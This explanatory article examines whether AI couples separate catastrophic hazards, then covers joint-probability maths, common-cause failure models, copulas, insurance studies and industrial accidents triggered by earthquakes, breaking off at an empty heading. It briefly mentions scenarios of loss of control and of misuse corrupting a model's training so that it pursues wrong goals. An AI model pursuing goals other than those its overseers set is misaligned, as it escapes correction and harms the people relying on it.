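# AI as a link between biological, nuclear, cyber and infrastructure catastrophes

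## What does it mean for AI to couple separate hazards?

Governments, insurers and scientists mostly study catastrophes one kind at a time. Epidemiologists estimate the danger of a pandemic, arms-control specialists that of a nuclear war, and engineers that of a long blackout, each with their own data and institutions. In recent years some researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) undermines this division of labour. They mean mainly general-purpose models, which can write software, analyse scientific papers and carry out tasks through other programs. Because a biologist, a hacker and a power company can all use the same model, they argue, it links dangers that used to have little to do with one another.

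### Hazards, risk and the single-hazard assessment

Most of the vocabulary comes from disaster research. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Epidemics and cyberattacks are both hazards. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets in places the hazard can strike. Vulnerability means the conditions that make them easier to harm.

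The meaning of "risk" is less settled. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In "AI is a risk", the word means a cause, and in "a 5 per cent risk" it means a probability. The last sense, which combines likelihood and severity, is the useful one for comparing hazards. Risk in this sense depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability together.

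For a house beside a river, the flood is the hazard, the low ground is the exposure, the unsealed cellar is the vulnerability, and the likely damage is the risk. An insurer who sets the premium from the river's past levels and the height of the cellar door is making a single-hazard assessment, which estimates the likelihood and harm of one hazard but leaves out its links to other hazards. If the owner keeps the cellar dry with an electric pump, the storm that raises the river can also bring down the power line and stop the pump when it is needed. Even if the insurer has the right figure for floods and the electricity company has the right figure for power cuts, they could still underestimate the damage.

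Analysts of AI often divide its risks into separate categories. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to quantify the risks of the most advanced models, gives four illustrative categories of catastrophe: disrupted transport and other infrastructure, compromised energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. Each has its own causal pathways and possibly its own loss distribution, which is how likely each amount of damage is. This division makes estimation manageable, but it separates transport from the power grid even though trains and air traffic control run on electricity.

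Disaster researchers have become warier of treating hazards as separate categories. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a web page by ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were suffering severe locust swarms when lockdowns stopped workers from moving. Together, the swarms and the restrictions strained food supplies far more than either might have alone. Researchers call such a combination of drivers or hazards a compound event.

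### Amplifying hazards and coupling them

"AI multiplies catastrophic risks" can mean that AI is an amplifier, making a hazard more likely or more harmful. It can also mean that AI creates a coupling, making the likelihood or harm of one hazard depend on another. People often treat these as the same claim, though either can be true without the other.

A hospital and a waterworks each have a backup generator that fails to start in one blackout out of a hundred, independently of the other. If both generators age until each fails twice in a hundred, the danger to each building grows, but the failures remain independent. If the town instead replaces the original pair with one shared generator that is just as reliable, each building loses its backup as often as before, so neither danger is amplified. But the two buildings now lose their backup together in one blackout out of a hundred, instead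 of one in ten thousand. An inspector who visited only the hospital could notice that its generator was ageing, but would find nothing wrong with the shared one.

AI could amplify separate hazards or couple them. A model that helps one criminal group write malicious software and an unrelated group work with a pathogen amplifies two hazards without linking them. If a grid operator and a hospital network replace two dependable scheduling programs with a single, equally dependable AI service, they couple two hazards without amplifying either.

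An amplifier can also act as a coupling if it changes over time, as when a capability arrives in jumps. If a new model makes cyberattacks and biological misuse easier in the same month, bad months for one will tend to be bad months for the other, even if the attackers have no connection to each other. The same capability would not have this effect if it stayed constant.

The literature does not distinguish amplification from coupling, which makes it easy to count a claim about one as support for the other. ALLFED calls AI a "threat multiplier" because it could heighten nuclear tensions, lower barriers to engineering bioweapons and make cyberattacks more powerful. This is a claim about amplification, because any one of those effects could be real without the others. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "risk amplifiers" differently, to mean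 competitive races, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures that worsen the dangers of AI itself. They also describe coupling when they write that categories of AI risk "amplify each other", as when misuse corrupts a model's training and leaves it pursuing the wrong goals.

### Four kinds of link

The shared generator is a common cause, meaning one event or condition that brings about several failures, none of which causes the others. A very large volcanic eruption would be a global example. Stauffer and colleagues estimate a one-in-six chance of such an eruption per century. Its gases would form a haze that reflects sunlight, cooling the surface and reducing harvests. Ash and altered climate patterns would also disrupt trade and transport. The poor harvests and broken supply routes would not have caused each other, but both would contribute to hunger.

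In a trigger, one hazard directly sets off another. The Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami of 2011 triggered the nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan. In a cascade, each failure in a chain causes the next. An independent investigation called the Fukushima disaster human-made, and poor communication among regulators, the plant's operator and the government made it worse.

A hazard can also cause harm by weakening a barrier, a safeguard that stops another failure from starting, spreading or doing harm. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, can do this without starting an outbreak. Microbes evolve until the usual drugs no longer work, so an infection that doctors would once have contained can spread. Researchers associated 4.95 million deaths with bacterial resistance in 2019.

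Finally, two hazards may compete for the same emergency response. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States and killed more than 1,200 people. A second emergency in the same week, even one with no physical connection to the storm, would have needed the same exhausted crews, vehicles and hospital beds. This kind of link is easy to miss because the hazards only have to overlap in time.

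### Who makes the coupling claim, and how strongly

The fullest recent statement of this idea is *Converging Risks* (May 2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, funded the project and ran it with the Federation. The organisers objected that nuclear, biological, cyber and AI specialists were discussing AI separately. They held six roundtables, the last on links across domains, and more than 300 people took part in the workshops. The report concludes that the most important change is a shift "from domain-specific risk to system-level risk".

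According to the report, AI is so broadly useful that it can strengthen attackers, add weaknesses to the systems they attack and worsen the consequences, all at once. Capabilities developed in one field carry over to another. And as AI speeds up decisions, people have less time to check a failure and stop it before it spreads. The claim about attackers mostly concerns amplification, but the report's more concrete cases show coupling. A cyberattack on an energy company could cut the power to military surveillance and decision-support systems that rely on AI, and so trigger their failure. False information about an attack could weaken a barrier against war by distorting a government's judgement of whether to retaliate. In a crisis, military and civilian users could compete for scarce computing power.

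The Federation of American Scientists presents these as possibilities, which fits its evidence. Workshops can collect what specialists know and fear, but they cannot measure how strong a link is. The project did not seek consensus, and some participants thought AI was mostly hype. The report sorts its worst-case scenarios under biology, nuclear and radiological threats, cyber, information and loss of control, and mentions the connections inside each. That may only show how hard it is to stop treating hazards separately, but it leaves the case for a system-level shift more asserted than worked out.

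The report also concedes that AI is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm". Instead, AI lowers barriers to entry, speeds up steps in existing kinds of attack and connects technical systems more tightly to effects in the physical world. The report allows that more capable systems might generate novel threats, but mostly sets those aside. On its summary page, the Federation of American Scientists writes that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. Familiar hazards can still be coupled, as when the cellar flooded because its pump depended on the power line. But the concession narrows the complaint against single-hazard assessment. If the categories of harm are familiar, a planner's list of hazards may be nearly complete, and the errors to look for are outdated estimates and missing links between entries.

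An earlier, more official source makes a weaker claim. The UN disaster office and the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, had profiled 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues, who included a Council author, asked specialists which of these could escalate into a global catastrophe, commonly defined as the loss of at least a tenth of humanity, or something worse. In the 254 responses they used, the ten hazards that drew the most agreement included deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, infrastructure disruption and international armed conflict. All 26 respondents who judged armed conflict thought it could escalate, whereas those who judged flash floods split 38 to 39.

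AI was missing from the 302 hazard profiles, but survey respondents raised it themselves, along with climate change. The briefing describes both as processes able to "create, modify or amplify other hazards". It links AI to engineered pathogens, cyberwarfare and decisions that escalate conflicts by accident. These links are expert opinion about what is plausible, and most of them concern amplification. The survey's lasting contribution is probably to have shown that a catalogue built hazard by hazard had no place for something that acts on many of them.

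*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, goes further and argues that building AI into infrastructure makes local failures more likely to cascade across "previously disconnected domains". This would be coupling in the full sense, because AI would create a connection where none existed. One of the study's experts describes AI in use along the whole oil and gas chain, from exploration to refineries and leak detection. Such wide use shows where a link could form, but not that a fault in one use would spread to the next. That depends on whether the uses share software, data or staff.

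Kasirzadeh instead describes links that build up slowly. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's resilience, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes irreversible collapse. Most writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable decline, focuses on what she calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event typically caused by a superintelligent machine. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". That definition excludes combinations of lesser hazards from the start.

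She describes how an initial disturbance spreads across connected systems, grows through feedback and causes a sudden transition at some threshold. She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these has to be catastrophic by itself. They are linked mainly because each uses up trust, money or attention that society would need to protect itself against the next.

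A thought experiment can show that such a path is coherent, but not that it is likely, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the threshold would lie. Her hypothesis also requires the disruptions to wear down the same resilience faster than society restores it; otherwise they would be separate harms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that disruption in one domain can weaken the institutions that manage another, but calls for separating evidence that a harmful mechanism exists from evidence that it could lead to permanent catastrophe.

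### The view of AI as a "normal technology"

How fast institutions recover and adapt is also central to the argument that they will cope. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". As the Federation of American Scientists describes their position, AI may matter as much as steam or electricity did, but its effects will arrive over decades, as people and organisations redesign their work around it. That would leave time to learn from small failures, write rules and keep fallbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor still see danger in brittle systems in safety-critical work, operators who trust software too much, and unskilled attackers who gain new abilities, but they resist the picture of AI as an autonomous force that outruns every institution.

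The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some systems are so complex, and leave so little slack between steps, that accidents are to be expected however careful the staff. (Perrow calls the lack of slack "tight coupling", a narrower idea than the dependence between hazards.) Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control replied that disciplined organisations can run hazardous systems safely for long periods. The Federation of American Scientists draws on both views but doubts that this discipline will transfer easily to AI. An aircraft carrier has one chain of command, whereas AI systems often span many organisations and countries. AI systems can also act too fast for people to deliberate, and their workings are hard to inspect.

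Electrification shows that a technology can spread slowly, stay under human control and still couple hazards that were once separate. Institutions absorbed it with safety codes, trained engineers and backup generators. But it also put hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges on a common supply, which is why a long blackout now counts as a catastrophe in its own right. The comparison with electricity, a favourite of those who see AI as a normal technology, therefore supports their view only in part.

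## How is the risk of hazards that interact calculated?

Whether a shared electricity supply leaves a town better or worse off depends partly on how often failures coincide and how much extra harm they cause when they do. Assessing hazards one at a time measures neither. Climate scientists, reactor engineers and insurers have each developed ways to estimate both, and most of the calculations are short.

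### Compound events in weather and climate

Many of the worst weather disasters have more than one cause. *Future climate risk from compound events* (Zscheischler, Westra et al., 2018) defines a compound event broadly, as any combination of drivers or hazards that adds to risk. A driver is a weather or climate process behind a hazard, such as the low-pressure system behind a storm. The paper warns that assessors can underestimate the risk if they look at one driver or hazard at a time, because the processes behind extreme events often interact.

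Earlier definitions were narrower. *Compound Hydrometeorological Extremes* (2021), a review article, quotes one from 2014 that requires an extreme impact to result from "multiple statistically dependent variables or events". Under that definition, the locust swarms and lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic would form a compound event only if they were statistically linked, whereas the 2018 definition includes them either way. The broader definition suits people who have to deal with the damage, since two unrelated disasters in the same month can do as much harm as two related ones. But estimating how often the combination will recur still requires knowing whether the events are linked.

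Many of the same researchers sorted compound events into four types in *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020). An event is preconditioned if an earlier condition makes a hazard more harmful. The group's slides, *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, give the example of a "false" spring. In 2010 the north-eastern United States had an extraordinarily warm winter and spring, and trees came into leaf early. A frost from 9 to 11 May then damaged the young leaves of sugar maples and stripped some trees completely. The same frost would probably have done little harm to closed buds.

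In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards produce an impact together. A low-pressure system near a river mouth can bring heavy rain inland and push the sea ashore as a storm surge, which keeps the river from draining when it is fullest. In a temporally compounding event, hazards follow one another. Western Japan suffered catastrophic floods in July 2018 and then a record heatwave, with damage of about 10 billion US dollars. In a spatially compounding event, hazards in several connected places add up to one impact. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can bring drought to north-eastern Brazil, South Africa and North America, causing maize harvests to fail on three continents that trade with one another.

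Zscheischler and colleagues describe the typology as having "soft boundaries" because some events fit more than one type. Drought and heat count as a multivariate event because they ruin crops together, but the drought also comes first and worsens the heat, because dry soil evaporates less water and more of the sun's energy warms the air. The types describe how hazards combine in time and space, but give little information about the mechanism. For example, El Niño is a common cause of several hazards, and the warm spring of 2010 weakened a barrier, the trees' winter dormancy. A probability calculation can handle both mechanisms if someone can estimate how much more likely or more harmful the combination has become.

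### Joint and conditional probability

The joint probability of two hazards is the chance that both happen within a stated period, such as a year. To find it, an analyst multiplies the chance of one hazard by the conditional probability of the other, which is its chance in those years when the first hazard happens:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the hazards are independent, the conditional probability of B equals its ordinary probability. Two independent hazards that each have a 1 per cent chance per year therefore both occur in 0.01 per cent of years, or once in 10,000 years on average.

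Multiplying the two single-hazard estimates assumes that neither hazard affects the other and that nothing affects both. The estimates alone do not justify this assumption. They are equally compatible with hazards that never occur in the same year and with hazards that always do, so the joint probability could lie anywhere between zero and 1 per cent. Analysts often make the assumption without noticing, because a spreadsheet with one row per hazard has nowhere to record it.

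The chance of at least one hazard is the sum of the separate chances minus the joint probability, because the sum counts years with both hazards twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For the independent pair, the formula gives a 1.99 per cent chance of at least one disaster. If the separate chances stay fixed, that chance falls as the joint probability grows.

A high conditional probability shows that two hazards depend on each other but does not show why. It looks the same in the records whether A sets off B, B sets off A, or a third event sets off both. The difference matters for prevention because a barrier between A and B would stop one from setting off the other but would not stop a third event from setting off both.

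### Failures with a shared cause

Reliability engineers encountered this problem with backup equipment. Multiplying the failure rates of the hospital's and the waterworks' separate generators gave one joint failure in 10,000 blackouts, and adding a third such generator would make it one in a million. Engineers distrust such figures for a nuclear power station's emergency generators, because those often share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and a building.

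The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out in one line. If Q is a component's total probability of failure and β is the fraction of it that comes from shared causes, then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The term (1 − β)Q covers failures that affect only one component, and βQ covers events that disable the whole group. If Q is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, each generator has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a shared cause disables them all. The probability of total failure is about 0.108 per cent with two generators (0.1 per cent plus 0.9 per cent squared) and about 0.100 per cent with three. Adding the third generator therefore makes almost no difference with even this modest shared cause, although it would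 make total failure a hundred times less likely if failures were independent.

The beta-factor model is crude because it treats every shared cause as all-or-nothing, so it cannot represent an event that disables two generators out of three. The NRC instead uses "alpha factors" for its own plant models, which analysts estimate by sorting past failure events by the number of components disabled and counting them. In a group of three, for example, one alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which exactly two components failed. The handbook still allows the beta factor where information about common causes is limited or unavailable, as it is for most pairs of catastrophes, because there are no records of past joint failures to count.

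Even nuclear engineers, who have decades of records, mostly model shared failures among duplicate parts of a single system. Some of their models also link equipment that neighbouring reactors can share. The NRC's standard plant models leave out common causes that affect different systems. The handbook calls this omission "nonconservative", meaning that it tends to understate the risk. The models leave these causes out because analysts file the failure data by reactor unit and component, and because groups that spanned several systems would be too large and complex for the existing formulas.

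Sequoyah, a nuclear plant in Tennessee, had some emergency feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by turbines, which protected against the failure of either kind of drive. But both kinds of pump contained similar packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, and in 1998 the packing failed in both. The handbook nonetheless recommends against modelling such faults explicitly, because records for 2006–2020 contain no comparable failure across different kinds of feedwater pump, and an estimate from so few cases would add more uncertainty than information. The choice is defensible, but it leaves analysts to judge the risk from parts shared by different equipment. An AI model built into two otherwise dissimilar services would be such a shared part.

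### A worked example with two hazards

The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. Suppose two hazards each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring per year. A shared cause that always produces both accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each hazard's chance, and the remaining chances are independent of each other. Suppose also that either hazard by itself causes one unit of damage, which could stand for any amount of money or number of lives.

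| | Independent hazards | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of neither | 98.01% | 98.11% |
| Chance of exactly one | 1.98% | 1.78% |
| Chance of both | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Chance of at least one | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Expected yearly loss if both together cost 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Expected yearly loss if both together cost 10 | 0.0208 | 0.0286 |

With the shared cause, both hazards strike in the same year about once in 925 years instead of once in 10,000. The chance of this happening at least once in a century rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Years with any disaster become slightly rarer, because more of the disasters fall in the same year. A planner who judged safety by the number of years with a disaster would think the shared cause had reduced the risk.

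Expected loss is the average yearly damage over a very long time. It is calculated by multiplying each outcome's damage by its probability and adding the results. If one disaster causes 1 unit of damage and two in the same year cause 10, the expected loss from independent hazards is 0.0198 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10, or 0.0208. With the shared cause it is about 0.0286, which is 38 per cent higher. But if two disasters cause only 2 units of damage, the expected loss is 0.02 in both cases, because the extra years with two disasters are offset by extra years with none.

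For hazards that each cost one unit, all of this fits into one formula:

expected loss = P(A) + P(B) + extra harm × P(A and B)

The extra harm is the loss when both hazards happen together minus the sum of their separate losses. If the separate losses add up to 2 units and the joint loss is 10, the extra harm is 8. Coupling changes the expected loss only through the extra harm, so if that is zero, the expected loss stays the same however tightly the hazards are linked. The extra harm can also be negative, as when a flood hits a house that a storm has already wrecked, and then coupling lowers the expected loss.

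Coupling can matter a great deal even when it leaves the average loss unchanged. If an insurer covers both hazards with reserves of 1.5 units, and the losses simply add, it is ruined only in years when both hazards strike. The shared cause makes those years eleven times as frequent. A hospital with a fixed number of beds faces a similar problem, because patients it could have treated in two separate years may die if they all arrive in one. Deaths in that year would then exceed the sum of what each hazard would cause alone, so coupling would also raise the average.

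The claim that AI couples catastrophes therefore requires showing both that AI makes them coincide more often than they would by chance and that they do more harm together than separately. Existing arguments tend to address only one of these. For example, a hospital network and a power grid are more likely to fail together if they depend on the same AI service, which concerns how often failures coincide. Kasirzadeh's account of a society worn down by successive disruptions is mainly about the extra harm, because each disruption leaves fewer defences against the next.

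The result also depends on whether the 1 per cent estimates already included the shared cause. If they did not, each hazard's chance rises to about 1.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 2.09 per cent. AI would then be amplifying the hazards as well as coupling them. An analyst might update both single-hazard estimates correctly and still multiply them, which gives a joint probability of 0.012 per cent. The true figure would be 0.11 per cent, about nine times higher, because multiplying treats the hazards as independent.

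The result also depends on the length of the period. If a disaster leaves a country vulnerable for only about a month, the relevant risk is that both hazards strike in the same month. Two independent hazards, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance, coincide in this way about once in 120,000 years. A shared cause that produces both at once still does so about once in 1,000 years. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 120 when the period is a month, compared with 11 when it is a year.

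### Dependence in the extremes

In the worked example a hazard either happens or does not. Floods, storms and epidemics vary in size, and the link between small ones may differ from the link between large ones. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which many people would use to measure these links, can be badly misleading. It is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) demonstrates the problem with counterexamples. Correlation is a natural measure for quantities that follow the bell curve or one of its close relatives, and the fallacies come from assuming that other quantities behave in the same way.

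Catastrophe losses are almost zero in most years and enormous in a few, which is far from a bell curve. With losses like these, the correlation between two hazards can be low even when they are strongly linked. The two hazards in the worked example coincide eleven times as often as they would by chance, but their correlation is only about 0.1 when each year is scored 1 if a hazard strikes and 0 if it does not. Most readers of a risk report would dismiss a figure that low.

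Statisticians use copulas to combine risk estimates for individual hazards. They replace each year's flood damage with its rank among all years, from the mildest to the worst, and do the same for storm damage. A copula is a mathematical rule that describes whether, and how strongly, the worst flood years tend to be the worst storm years too. Because ranks don't show the size of the damage, the analyst can keep each single-hazard estimate unchanged and choose the dependence separately. This is convenient for insurers, who often have one good model for floods and another for wind.

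Different copulas can give similar results for ordinary years but different results for extreme ones. The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the bell curve. With a correlation of 0.7, if wind damage reaches its 1-in-100-year level, there is a 27 per cent chance that flood damage reaches its own 1-in-100-year level in the same year. At the 1-in-1,000-year level, the chance falls to 16 per cent. The Gumbel copula makes high extremes more likely to occur together. With the same rank correlation, it gives a chance of about 58 per cent at both levels. Wind and flood damage would then both reach their 1-in-1,000-year levels in the same year about once every 1,700 years, compared with once every 6,300 years under the Gaussian copula.

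Tail dependence is the strength of the link between two quantities when both are extreme. For high extremes, the tail-dependence coefficient is the chance that one quantity exceeds a high rank given that the other does, in the limit as that rank approaches the top. *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) compares ways to estimate it. For a Gaussian copula, the coefficient is zero at any correlation below 1, so the most extreme events are practically independent. An analyst who uses this copula out of habit therefore assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that the worst disasters rarely coincide.

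There are seldom enough data to settle the choice, because joint extremes are rare by definition. In a 2020 study included in the slides by Zscheischler and colleagues, Kornhuber and co-authors found that simultaneous heatwaves in North America, western Europe and western Asia were 22 times as likely in weeks when high-altitude winds formed a pattern of seven large waves around the hemisphere. The physical mechanism is plausible, but they identified only three such events, two of them during the wave pattern, so one event more or fewer would change the factor a great deal.

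Small correlations can cause trouble as well. Cooke, Kousky and Joe studied "micro correlations", links between individual risks that are too weak to attract attention but grow when someone adds many risks together. Suppose that every pair of insured houses in a country has a correlation of just 0.01. For two portfolios of N such houses, the correlation r between single houses becomes

Nr ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

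With 100 houses in each portfolio, this comes to about 0.5, and with 1,000 houses to about 0.9. Losses specific to individual houses average out in a large portfolio, while the small part of the risk that the houses share accumulates. An insurer that bought both portfolios to spread its risk would spread it much less than it expected. Adding risks together can also strengthen tail dependence, under conditions that Cooke and colleagues describe as poorly understood.

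### How large is the error in practice?

In February 2022 the storms Dudley, Eunice and Franklin struck Britain and north-western Europe within nine days. They brought gales, floods, snow and landslips, and cost insurers between £2.5 billion and £4.2 billion. Insurers had usually modelled wind and flood damage separately, which assumes that a windy winter is no more likely than any other to be wet. In *What if it's a perfect storm?*, an article on a blog for Bank of England staff, Hillier, Perkins and colleagues (2023) estimated how much difference this assumption makes.

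The authors drew on 240 simulated years from the UK Met Office's climate projections and found a correlation of about 70 per cent between extreme wind and inland flooding in winter. The simulations tracked river flows and not just rain, because heavy rain does not always make a river dangerous. They checked this against losses on Britain's railways from 2006 to 2018, which showed a similar correlation. They then linked the yearly totals from commercial models of wind and flood damage using five methods, including the Gaussian and Gumbel copulas.

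The combined loss that insurers would face once in 200 years was 10–12 per cent higher with the correlation than under the assumption of independence. This figure is net of reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. The Gumbel copula added another 1–2 per cent, while a weaker correlation of 40 per cent reduced the increase to 7–10 per cent. Four large insurers needed only 2–4 per cent more capital because they also carry many unrelated risks. A less diversified firm could plausibly need 6–10 per cent more. A loss that managers expected once every ten years would occur about once every nine years.

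A follow-up study with different damage models produced a similar result. Hillier, Champion and colleagues (2024), in *Open-access R code for translating the co-occurrence of natural hazards into impact*, used 4,731 simulated years from models owned by the insurance broker Aon. Taking both studies together, they put the increase at up to about 10–14 per cent. The agreement gives some confidence in the damage models, but it does not independently test the correlation, which came from the same climate research. The follow-up also measured flood severity roughly, by counting flood events per year, and this count tracked flood losses only weakly. Aon cautioned that the result did not show that any particular firm, or the sector, was short of capital.

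The error of about 10 per cent in the insurance studies is in the total loss in a very bad year, whereas the elevenfold error in the worked example is in how often both hazards strike, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. In Aon's models the most extreme wind losses are about twice the most extreme flood losses, so the worst years for insurers are often those with extreme wind losses, and a correlated flood adds to a total that is already high. The studies also add wind and flood losses together, so they omit the extra damage if a flood delays repairs to gale-damaged roofs and rain ruins the rooms below.

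Research on the river Elbe in Germany distinguishes more clearly between average and extreme damage. In *The role of spatial dependence for large-scale flood risk estimation*, Metin, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 years of weather, the resulting flow through the rivers and over the dikes, and the damage to homes. They divided the German part of the river's catchment into 29 areas and calculated the total damage in three ways. The first kept the simulated pattern of flooding. The second assumed that the areas were independent, so they shuffled the damage among different events 1,000 times and took the median result. The third assumed complete dependence, so that a 200-year flood meant 200-year damage in every area at once.

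The expected annual damage was the same in all three cases, because total damage is a sum over areas and the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated. The same was true in the worked example when two disasters did two units of damage. But for the damage expected once in 200 years, assuming independence gave a figure about 40 per cent too low, and assuming complete dependence gave one about 40 per cent too high. For the damage expected once in 1,000 years, complete dependence gave about 620 million euros, compared with about 360 million in the realistic simulation.

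For smaller floods, which occur more often than about once in 87 years, assuming complete dependence instead underestimated the damage. If every area has a moderate flood at the same time, most dikes hold and there is little damage anywhere. A real moderate flood is uneven, and it may spare most of the catchment but overwhelm the dikes in a few places. Whether the assumption overestimates or underestimates damage can therefore depend on how rare the event is and where the barriers fail.

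These results come from a simulation that Metin and colleagues treated as the truth when judging the other two. In their model, water can flow over a dike but never break it, and the artificial weather probably makes heavy rain too similar across neighbouring areas. With more realistic weather, the correct answer would move somewhat closer to independence. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that the average stays the same while the extremes shift.

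Studies of flood risk across Europe have found both underestimates and overestimates. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, reports that assessments of European floods used to ignore correlations between river basins and so seriously underestimated the risk. This matters for the European Union's Solidarity Fund, which helps member states after disasters and may have to pay several in the same year. But flood maps often rest on the opposite assumption, that everywhere floods equally badly at once, which is less likely the larger the region. Nguyen, Metin and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring spatial dependence misestimates flood risk at the European scale*, found that this assumption overstated the 200-year risk about 2.5-fold in England, 3-fold in Germany and 3.5-fold in Europe.

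Hillier, Perkins and colleagues point out that hazards can be in anti-phase, so that a bad year for one is usually a mild year for the other. An insurer that covers both carries less risk than it would if they were independent, and can seek out such pairs.

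## What happens when natural disasters set off industrial accidents?

An earthquake or flood at a refinery or chemical plant can start a fire and also stop the pumps that firefighters need to put it out. Adding up separate damage estimates, which often works well enough for insurers combining flood and wind damage, can therefore give a total that is far too low. Hennion, Homobono and Ledenvic (2024), in *Agressions naturelles et installations industrielles, notamment Seveso*, a review for the French government, trace the word for such accidents, "natech" (from "natural" and "technological"), to a 1994 article by two North American researchers.

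### How natech accidents differ from ordinary ones

*NaTech* (2025), a note from BARPI, the French government's bureau for industrial accidents, describes a chlorine leak at a chemical plant in Savoie, in south-eastern France. In June 2023 lightning struck near the plant, which lost power. Without compressed air, the isolation valves around a chlorine pump apparently closed, pressure built up, and a few litres of chlorine leaked into a closed room. The incident ended well because nearly everything else worked, including the sensors that located the leak, and a team with breathing apparatus could reach it.

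An earthquake or flood may damage a plant's tanks while also cutting off its water and power and blocking the fire brigade's access. In an ordinary accident, which usually starts with one fault in an otherwise intact plant, these services are still available. According to Casson Moreno, Ricci and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Past Accidents Triggered by Natural Events*, industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards (natech accidents) can also involve several failures at once and are likely to spread to neighbouring equipment.

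Natural hazards can be much more frequent than the accidents that safety engineers are willing to accept. *A comprehensive analysis of the occurrence of Natech events* (Ricci, Casson Moreno and Cozzani, 2021) gives the chance of a major hurricane on the southern coast of the United States as about 2 per cent per year, and the tolerable frequency of a severe accident as usually below once in 100,000 years. If one in 2,000 such hurricanes caused a severe accident at a plant, hurricanes alone would bring the plant to that limit.

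### Kocaeli, 1999

An earthquake struck north-western Turkey early on 17 August 1999, killing about 17,500 people and starting three fires at the Tüpraş oil refinery near Izmit. The fullest account is *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake* (Girgin, 2011), a study by a European Commission researcher rather than an official inquiry. For the refinery, it relies mainly on interviews in 2010 with safety managers who had fought the fires, so its account of their decisions may be too favourable.

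The refinery had emergency plans, firefighting equipment and several sources of water and power. But the earthquake wrecked the main pipelines and pumping stations that brought water from Lake Sapanca, and the national grid failed. The refinery also held about 36,000 cubic metres of water on site, but the shaking threw much of it out of the uncovered tanks. Diesel generators could run the pumps only at a much lower capacity.

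Crews put out the first fire, in a chemical store, within half an hour. The second began when a 115-metre chimney fell on a furnace and a pipe rack, breaking 63 pipes. Crews put it out in about four hours, but it flared up again at noon because the broken pipes were connected to burning tanks of naphtha, a highly flammable oil product. Nobody could reach the valves that could have cut off the fuel because they were too close to those tanks.

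The naphtha had caught fire when the tanks' floating roofs bounced against the walls and struck sparks. After seven hours the crews had put out the fires in two of the four burning tanks and had the other two under control. Then a joint at the bottom of one tank gave way, and the fire spread along an open ditch to more tanks. After 16 hours the crews withdrew. The authorities evacuated everyone within five kilometres, which halted the search for survivors under collapsed buildings. Firefighters put out the last tank fire on 21 August, with help from several countries.

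The halted search is an example of the extra harm in the formula for expected loss. People trapped under the rubble would have had a better chance of being rescued if the refinery fire had happened at another time.

Elsewhere on Izmit Bay, the earthquake damaged three tanks at the AKSA acrylic-fibre plant, which released about 6,500 tonnes of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid. The concrete basins meant to hold a spill cracked and overflowed. The earthquake also broke the water pipes, leaving the vapour-suppression system without pressure. The spill then made the emergency generator unusable, because it stood so close to the tanks that running it could have ignited the vapour. The accident therefore involved both a common cause, the earthquake that damaged the tanks and pipes, and a cascade from the spill to the generator. Local hospitals, already full of earthquake casualties, could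 not properly treat people with symptoms of poisoning.

The refinery's owners had some warning. An earthquake in 1967 had set fire to the crude-oil unit, though Girgin thinks people had probably forgotten this. A 1976 study gave 6.5 to 7.0 as the maximum magnitude to expect during the tanks' 50-year life, below the 7.4 of the 1999 earthquake. Yet the same study estimated that a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would occur about once in 125 years, which implies about a one-in-three chance of one within 50 years.

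### Crosby, Texas, 2017

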